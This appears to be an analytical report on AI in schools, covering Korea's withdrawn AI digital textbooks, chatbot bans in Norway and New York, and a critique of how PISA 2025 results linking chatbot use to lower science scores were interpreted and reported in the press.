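Korea's AI digital textbooks were online courses that assessed a student's level, chose exercises to match and showed the teacher which students were struggling. They resembled older intelligent tutoring systems more than ChatGPT. Private companies developed them and the education ministry approved them. Schools began using them in March 2025 for maths, English and computing, starting with the third and fourth years of primary school and the first years of middle and high school. The government had intended to make them compulsory and to add more subjects by 2028.

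Opposition began well before the launch. In 2024, more than 50,000 people signed a petition asking the government to delay the textbooks. Parents worried about screen time, reading skills and their children's data. Teachers said they had too little time to try the textbooks and too little training, although Korea had one of the highest rates of AI training in TALIS. In January 2025 the ministry partly gave way by letting each school decide whether to use the textbooks for the first year, and only about a third did at first. After lessons began, teachers also complained of technical faults and extra work.

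In August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly reclassified the products from textbooks to supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but many stopped, and the companies lost the prospect of a compulsory national market.

The companies were still affected in late 2026. They had laid off developers and were cutting recruitment and investment, according to Park's (2026) newspaper article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* ("Government calls for AI education but treats edtech poorly"). Work on a law to support these companies had made little progress.

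The OECD's short description of Korea, published five months after the law changed, says that Korea has licensed AI tutors and made them available as "AI digital learning materials". That term matches their new legal status, but the OECD doesn't mention that the government had intended them to be compulsory textbooks, or that parents and teachers had objected. There is no evidence that Korea's funding for the book influenced the description, but a government thinking of copying the programme would have needed to know how it ended.

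Korea's reversal doesn't prove that the textbooks taught badly, because no randomised trial of them appears to exist and most schools that tried them had used them for only one term. Korea lost its chance to find out how well they taught because it tried to introduce them everywhere before convincing the people who would have to use them.

The Korean government still supports AI in education. From March 2027, it will give university students free access to paid versions of generative AI services, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to provide free access to paid versions of generative AI services* (2026). The plan is compatible with the order the OECD recommended, in which general-purpose chatbots come last, but it will improve learning only if students use the services for more than finished answers.

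### Greece, England and rural Brazil

Greece is trying ChatGPT Edu in selected upper secondary schools under a 2025 partnership with OpenAI. The OECD reports that the pilot includes teacher training and monitoring of the effects on teaching. Estonia's app uses the same product, but with instructions to guide students instead of giving them answers. Without similar instructions, the Greek pilot would depend more on teachers' guidance, as the Nigerian programme did.

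England's education department has a "content store" of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised student assessments, which developers can use to train AI models for English schools. The curriculum documents should help a tool stay on topic, but a tool won't learn from them when to give a hint. The assessments may be more useful because they contain students' real mistakes.

In the Brazilian project, students write essays by hand, a teacher photographs them with a phone, and software analyses them and returns feedback when there is a connection. The OECD describes this as a large experiment showing that AI can provide feedback in rural schools with unreliable internet. It is the most practical example of the equal-access recommendation, because it doesn't require every child to have a laptop. But delivering feedback doesn't show that students learned from it. The OECD also suggests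 small language models that run on a phone offline. These would remove the wait for a connection, but they are less capable than large models.

### Restrictions on chatbots in schools

In June 2026, Norway decided to keep generative AI out of primary schools (Bonk, 2026, *Norway imposes broad restrictions on AI for elementary school kids*). On 2 September, New York City banned students from using AI for one year, from pre-school to eighth grade, when students are about 13. Klein (2026), in *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, reports that the ban affects nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's public school students, and describes it as part of a growing American movement to limit AI and screen time in schools.

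The city is removing all generative AI software for students in these grades and banning companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) adds that up to 50,000 high school students can join five pilot programmes, with no more than five classes per school. Other high school students will have AI literacy lessons twice a year.

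New York's stated aim is to protect children's education and mental health, according to New Vision's *New York bans AI use for students until high school* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the technology industry wants people to believe AI-powered early education is inevitable and necessary, and added, "We do not see it that way."

In Britain, the minister Paul Waugh said in November that schools should not use AI chatbots, and spoke of "potential harm" (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He was answering a Conservative question, not announcing a new law. His statement is hard to reconcile with England's content store, unless he meant only general-purpose chatbots.

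These restrictions fit the first stage of the OECD's sequence, and caution is reasonable because there is little evidence on young children. Most of the experiments behind the OECD's warning involved teenagers or adults, so they don't show that supervised use harms younger children. New York's ban also covers grades 6 to 8, where the Tennessee trial found small gains from a programme that included Khanmigo.

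A school ban doesn't stop a 12-year-old in New York from pasting a maths problem into ChatGPT at home, where copying is easiest. The ban does guarantee some hours of practice without AI, which may help a lot if teachers set the important work in class. The city could have learned more by exempting some schools at random and comparing their students' unaided test scores with those of other students after a year. If more classes apply for the high school pilots than the city can accept, it could still choose among them at random and make a similar comparison.

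### The case for moving faster

The best argument for faster adoption is that students already use AI. Most Estonian upper secondary students were doing so before AI Leap began. Apolitical presents a ban as unrealistic and warns that, without guidance, students with good study skills would use chatbots to get ahead while others relied on them and fell behind. Visak makes a similar point about younger students in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), saying "we are not blind" to how many of them use AI.

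This is a strong case for teaching students about chatbots and changing homework, but a weaker one for giving them another chatbot, because they can keep using the one they already have. Estonia is counting on enough students preferring an app that makes them think, and the figures from March 2026 don't show whether they will.

Others make an economic argument. Euronews reported that when AI Leap was announced, Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, said the country's competitiveness depended on preparing young people for AI. In *산업 AX 촉진부터 교육 주권 확보까지*, Park (2026) reports that speakers at an event in the Korean parliament's offices on 1 December 2026 called for a national strategy to develop AI education technology, extend it to workplace training and support exports. They also said Korea needed to secure its "educational sovereignty". The industry's trade association helped organise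 the event, and its members would benefit from such a strategy.

The OECD makes a more limited version of this argument. It says programmers' job prospects now depend on being able to code with generative AI, although they must still understand the basic concepts. Skill with AI may well help students find work, but that doesn't show they learn maths or writing better with a chatbot. Today's ten-year-olds will also be using very different AI products by the time they start work. The argument is stronger for the vocational students now joining AI Leap, many of whom will have jobs within a year or two.

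## What PISA 2025 found about chatbot use and test scores

The OECD published PISA 2025 on 8 September 2026, before Estonia's trial had produced any results. It was the OECD's first international test to include questions about chatbots. In science, students who never or almost never used AI to draft written work scored 28 points higher than those who used it daily, a gap of more than a year's learning by the OECD's rule of thumb. The OECD could not tell whether chatbots had caused any of the gap, because students had decided for themselves how to use AI.

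### The test and the questionnaire

More than 760,000 students aged 15 took part in PISA 2025, in 91 countries and "economies", the OECD's word for places such as Macao. PISA tests whether students can apply what they know in reading, maths and science, and science was the main subject in 2025. Students don't revise for the test and it doesn't affect their grades, according to *PISA 2025*, a guide to the results by Andreas Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education. They may not use a chatbot during the test, so the scores show what they can do alone. But each student takes the test only once, so PISA can't measure how much anyone has gained or lost.

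In a questionnaire, students also reported how often they used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for four purposes: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". The answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". The published results don't separate general-purpose chatbots from educational tools, so they don't show whether educational tools work better, as the OECD claimed in January.

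Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States each missed at least one of the OECD's sampling standards. Their results could be biased if the students who took part differed from those who didn't. The OECD advises particular caution with questionnaire answers from Albania and the United States because they cover too few students. Even basic background information, such as family circumstances, is missing for a large share of the American sample.

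### How many students used chatbots

In OECD countries, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Learning was the most common of four purposes, followed by research, drafting and summarising. Only 14% never or almost never used AI for any of them, and about one in five used it almost daily.

These figures are easier to compare across countries than those from earlier surveys of student use, because everyone answered the same questions. Almost 40% of students in Japan had not used AI for any of the four purposes, compared with 4% in Viet Nam. In Viet Nam, 52% used it at least weekly to draft texts, as did more than 40% in nine other places, including Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. But in 20 countries and economies, more than half of students drafted with AI no more than twice a year.

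American students appear to have used AI slightly less than average. *Thriving in a Complex World*, an account of a discussion held by the American education non-profit NCEE, reports that 15% used it every day to help them learn and another 22% used it weekly. The total of 37% is below the OECD's 46%, but the extra warning about questionnaire answers applies to the American figure.

### Science scores by purpose and frequency

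The OECD's main analysis, in the PISA report chapter *Student school life and beyond*, found that the link between AI use and science scores depended on what students used AI for.

| Purpose | Users compared with non-users | Highest-scoring users |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting texts | Lower | Monthly and weekly users, by a smaller margin than for the next two purposes |
| Summarising set reading | Lower | Monthly and weekly users |
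| Preliminary research | Lower | Monthly and weekly users |
| "To help me learn" | About the same for weekly users, lower for the rest | Weekly users |

The most quoted numbers are for drafting with AI. Students who never or almost never did this scored 509 in science, and those who did it every day or almost every day scored 481, according to *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a Bloomberg story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The OECD adjusted both scores for family background, using a regression to predict what students in each group would score if their socio-economic status were the same.

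Each regression covered one purpose. Students who draft with AI every day probably summarise with it too, so the same students may account for much of the gap in both comparisons. Adding the gaps together would count those students twice.

Schleicher puts the average lead of non-users over all users on the three specific tasks at about 20 points. This is smaller than 28 because it includes monthly and weekly users as well as daily ones.

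The Star reports that students who used AI "to help me learn" weekly outperformed everyone else, including non-users, while the OECD describes these weekly users and non-users as performing at a similar level, so any lead must be small. The category is also vague, since a student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and one who asks for the answer to question 4 could both say that AI helps them learn.

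### Converting points into school years

The OECD treats 20 points as roughly one year of learning, which gives:

28 ÷ 20 = 1.4 school years

The Star rounds this to "roughly a year and a half". The 20-point rule is an average, and Schleicher's published estimates for ten places differ widely. The table converts the same 28 points using some of those estimates.

| Place | Science points gained in one school year | 28 points in school years |
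|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 28.1 | 1.0 |
| England | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| Austria | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Ireland | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| United States | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Serbia | 13.7 | 2.0 |

The same 28-point gap equals one school year in Scotland and two in Serbia. But 28 points is the OECD average, not Serbia's own gap, so this doesn't mean that Serbian students who draft with AI are two years behind. Schleicher also warns against applying the yearly gains over long periods, since they describe only how fast students learn at about age 15.

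Expressing the gap as an effect size avoids having to define a year of learning. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that the standard deviation was 100 points, so a 28-point gap is an effect size of about 0.28. That is medium by the OECD's labels and nearer to small by Cohen's. The 28 points are also about a third of the 85-point gap in science between students from the most and least advantaged families.

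A 28-point gap means only that one group scored higher than another on the day of the test. Describing the gap as "years of learning" also makes it sound as if students lost something they once had.

Another result in the same guide is that students who believe they can become more intelligent scored 28 points higher than those who don't, after adjustment for family background. Schleicher points out that doing well at school may lead students to believe this, as well as the reverse. Likewise, doing badly at school may lead students to use chatbots.

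### Could weaker students be using chatbots more?

A modest difference in habits would be enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose 100 weaker students all score 425, 100 stronger students all score 565, and chatbots have no effect on anyone.

| Invented students | Daily users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (score 425) | 60 | 40 |
| Stronger (score 565) | 40 | 60 |
| Average score | 481 | 509 |

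The averages in the example match the reported ones exactly, although AI did not reduce any student's learning. The gap appears because weaker students were somewhat more likely to use AI every day. Adjusting for family background would not remove the gap if weaker and stronger students came from similar families.

The OECD would need a measure of how good students were before they began using chatbots. PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so it has no earlier scores for the same students.

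Family background is unlikely to explain why students who didn't use AI for schoolwork scored higher than frequent users. The non-users tended to come from poorer families and the frequent users from richer ones, and richer students usually score higher. Adjusting for background would therefore normally widen the non-users' lead.

Low motivation doesn't easily explain daily users' low scores either. Daily users tended to be more curious than other students, so chatbots don't seem to attract mainly students who are bored with school. Weekly users generally had the highest intrinsic motivation, or interest in learning for its own sake. Other possible causes of the daily users' low scores are weaker earlier achievement, inaccurate answers to the questionnaire and harm from chatbots.

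The scores of light users are the best evidence that harm from AI use doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. Students who used AI to summarise texts once or twice a year scored lower than both non-users and students who did so monthly or weekly. The pattern was similar for students who used AI for research. Using AI for one or two summaries a year is very unlikely to have made anyone noticeably worse at science. The light users must have differed from the others in some other way, and the daily users may have too.

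A direct effect is also harder to believe because the OECD compared these students' science scores. A student who has a chatbot draft essays misses practice in writing, but PISA does not test essay writing. Missing that practice could affect science scores indirectly, through reading and reasoning, but a general difference between the two groups of students could produce a gap in science scores just as easily.

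### Schools, countries and unreliable answers

Differences between schools may explain part of the gap. In ten countries and economies, including Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye, they account for at least half of the variation in scores. If less academic schools there set more homework that a chatbot can do, or have looser rules on AI, their students will use AI more and score lower for unrelated reasons. The OECD adjusted the scores for each student's family background but not for the school's intake, although it adjusts for both elsewhere in the chapter. Comparing students within the same school would be better than adjusting for both.

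The gap also varied between countries, and in some it was reversed. Students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 36 points lower in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada, though both countries missed sampling standards. In Thailand and Macao, such students scored 24 and 21 points higher. Schleicher doesn't say whether these four figures are adjusted for family background, and in Thailand regular access to AI may be partly a sign of a richer family. Lessons and homework also differ between countries, so the same tool might help students in one and harm them in another.

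Comparing countries is less informative. Places where students used AI more tended to score lower in science, but differences in AI use account for only 16% of the variation in average scores. National income per person accounts for about 50%, according to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*. Singapore has heavy AI use and the second-highest science score, while Japan and Estonia score well with less use. The OECD suggests that lower-performing school systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for their weaknesses, in which case the low scores would have come before the heavy use.

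All the figures on chatbot use are self-reported by students and have the same weaknesses as teachers' answers in TALIS. Careless answers could be a bigger problem. A student who rushes through the questionnaire, ticking "every day" for everything, may also rush through the science test. That would lower the average score of daily users even if the student had never used a chatbot. This is a realistic concern because students reported trying less hard on the test in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

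Missing answers are probably a problem too. All students in OECD countries averaged 482 in science, only one point more than the daily drafters. But if non-users scored 509 and users about 20 points less, both groups were above 482. The adjustment for family background may explain a little of this mismatch, but it's more likely that many low-scoring students didn't answer the questions about AI. Their AI use is unknown, so including them could widen or narrow the gap.

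The OECD cautions that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance" and may reflect who uses AI and how. But the results don't rule out a negative impact either. Trials with ordinary chatbots have found losses in some settings, and harm to some students could easily account for part of a gap this size.

### Students who had to check AI's answers

About six in ten students in OECD countries said their teachers had asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information. Of these, 46% had done so sometimes, about a third often and 22% very often. About eight in ten students had assessed information they found online.

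Among students who used AI daily, those who regularly had to assess its output in lessons scored 13 points higher in science, according to The Star. By the 20-point rule, that is about two-thirds of a school year. The OECD similarly reports that students who used AI at least weekly to help them learn and had also assessed its output in class did slightly better than students who used AI less or not at all.

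This benefit is plausible, since a student who has found three mistakes in a chatbot's account of the water cycle has practised some science and may read the next answer more carefully. But richer students were more likely to have had such lessons, and the OECD mentions no adjustment for family background in its chart of these scores. In a footnote, it says that after accounting for the background of students and their schools, it found no overall link between assessing AI output and science scores, though the link with assessing ordinary online information remained.

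The footnote covers students in general, so daily users could still benefit. But it makes the 13-point difference weak evidence for AI literacy lessons, because richer families and better schools probably explain some of the gap. The OECD made a stronger claim in its press release, which said these students had been "taught how to assess" AI information. The students had reported only being given such tasks, which teachers can set without teaching students how to do them.

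### Reading scores were already falling

Average reading scores in OECD countries also fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, but the match is a coincidence. The science figure compares groups of students who took the test in 2025, while the reading figure compares 15-year-olds who took the test ten years apart.

Reading scores peaked around 2012, according to the OECD, a decade before ChatGPT appeared. The published changes imply that scores then fell at an increasing rate, by about 3 points between 2015 and 2018, 11 between 2018 and 2022, and 14 between 2022 and 2025. Students took the 2022 test before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots can't have caused the decline up to that point, which is about half of the total since 2015.

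The timing leaves open whether chatbots contributed to the second half of the decline. Schleicher gives a good reason to look for older causes. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores followed earlier falls in PIRLS, a reading test that children aged about 9 or 10 took in 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, a blog post based on the guide, Schleicher suggests several likely causes, including more reading on screens, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school, but chatbots are not among them.

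Between 2018 and 2025, reading scores fell most among the richest quarter of students, and richer students also use AI more often. This could revive the suspicion that chatbots hurt students' reading, but the OECD has not shown that the students whose reading suffered were the ones using chatbots. Richer students may also differ from poorer students in many other ways, such as how much their reading habits have changed.

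Science provides a rough check on the idea that AI use caused the whole gap between users and non-users. Suppose half of all students drafted with AI and each lost 20 points because of it:

expected fall in the average = 0.5 × 20 = 10 points

The average science score in OECD countries fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD describes as stable. Better teaching or recovery from the pandemic could have hidden a larger loss, but only by adding about 7 points in three years. A smaller effect, or one limited to the heaviest users, would fit the figures more easily.

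### How Schleicher and the press interpreted the results

Schleicher's interpretation varied with the format. In his guide, he calls the PISA data "at best" a "mixed bag" and notes that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. In his foreword to the OECD's results, he compares learning to sport, which makes people fit only if they take part, and says AI should be "a scaffold, not a crutch". The OECD is blunter on a page introducing a video interview with him, where it says that "higher performing students tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". This leaves out the finding that weekly users did as well as non-users when they used AI to learn.

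The comparison with sport is a reasonable summary of research on effort and memory, but it is not a PISA finding, because no one measured how hard students were thinking when they used a chatbot. Schleicher also cites the OECD's January book to explain why AI users might score lower. The PISA results are consistent with the January warning about cognitive offloading, but they don't independently confirm it.

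He also compares AI in schools to a vaccine, which few countries would give to millions of children without rigorous trials. This is a good argument for testing chatbots before schools adopt them. But by the same standard, a survey can't establish that chatbots do harm, just as comparing people who chose a vaccine with people who refused it would be a poor test of its side effects.

Some of the coverage presented the comparison as proof that AI caused lower scores. In the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) writes that PISA found AI "has led to a decline" in skills and test scores. Further down, he quotes the OECD's statement that the results don't necessarily imply this, and notes that scores were falling long before chatbots. The page's title in search results is "AI is hurting student test scores", so many people will have seen the claim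 without the correction.

Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) wrongly states that "where the machine wrote the essay, scores fell" unless lessons had taught students to check it. No student's score fell, because each student took the test once. The OECD's results on checking AI output also concern students who used AI to help them learn, not those who used it to write essays.

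In the headline of *ChatGPT et l'IA rendent-ils vraiment les élèves plus bêtes*, on the French technology site Journal du Geek, Jonniaux (2026) asks whether AI really makes students more stupid, "as the latest PISA report suggests". The OECD does not suggest this. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists "excessive use of AI" among the causes of the general decline, alongside shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers. The OECD does not make this claim about AI, which conflates the gap between students with the long fall in scores.

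The Star's headline is literally accurate, since students who used AI for specific tasks did get lower scores, but most readers will probably take it to mean that AI lowered their scores. The Chilean news site El Mostrador was more careful. The headline of its *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) says that frequent AI use "does not guarantee" better results at school, and the summary below mentions the OECD's warning that the results don't prove causation.

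Independent researchers do not appear to have published a detailed critique of the chatbot results by early December 2026. The OECD and Schleicher themselves raise the most obvious objection, that weaker students may use AI more. Some countries could test this without waiting for another round of PISA. Most of the students were already 13 when ChatGPT appeared, so a country with national tests at the end of primary school may have their marks from before then. If it could link those marks to the PISA answers, researchers could compare daily users with non-users who had done equally well in primary school. This would not be a randomised trial, but if the gap shrank from 28 points to, say, 5, weaker students' heavier use would explain most of it.
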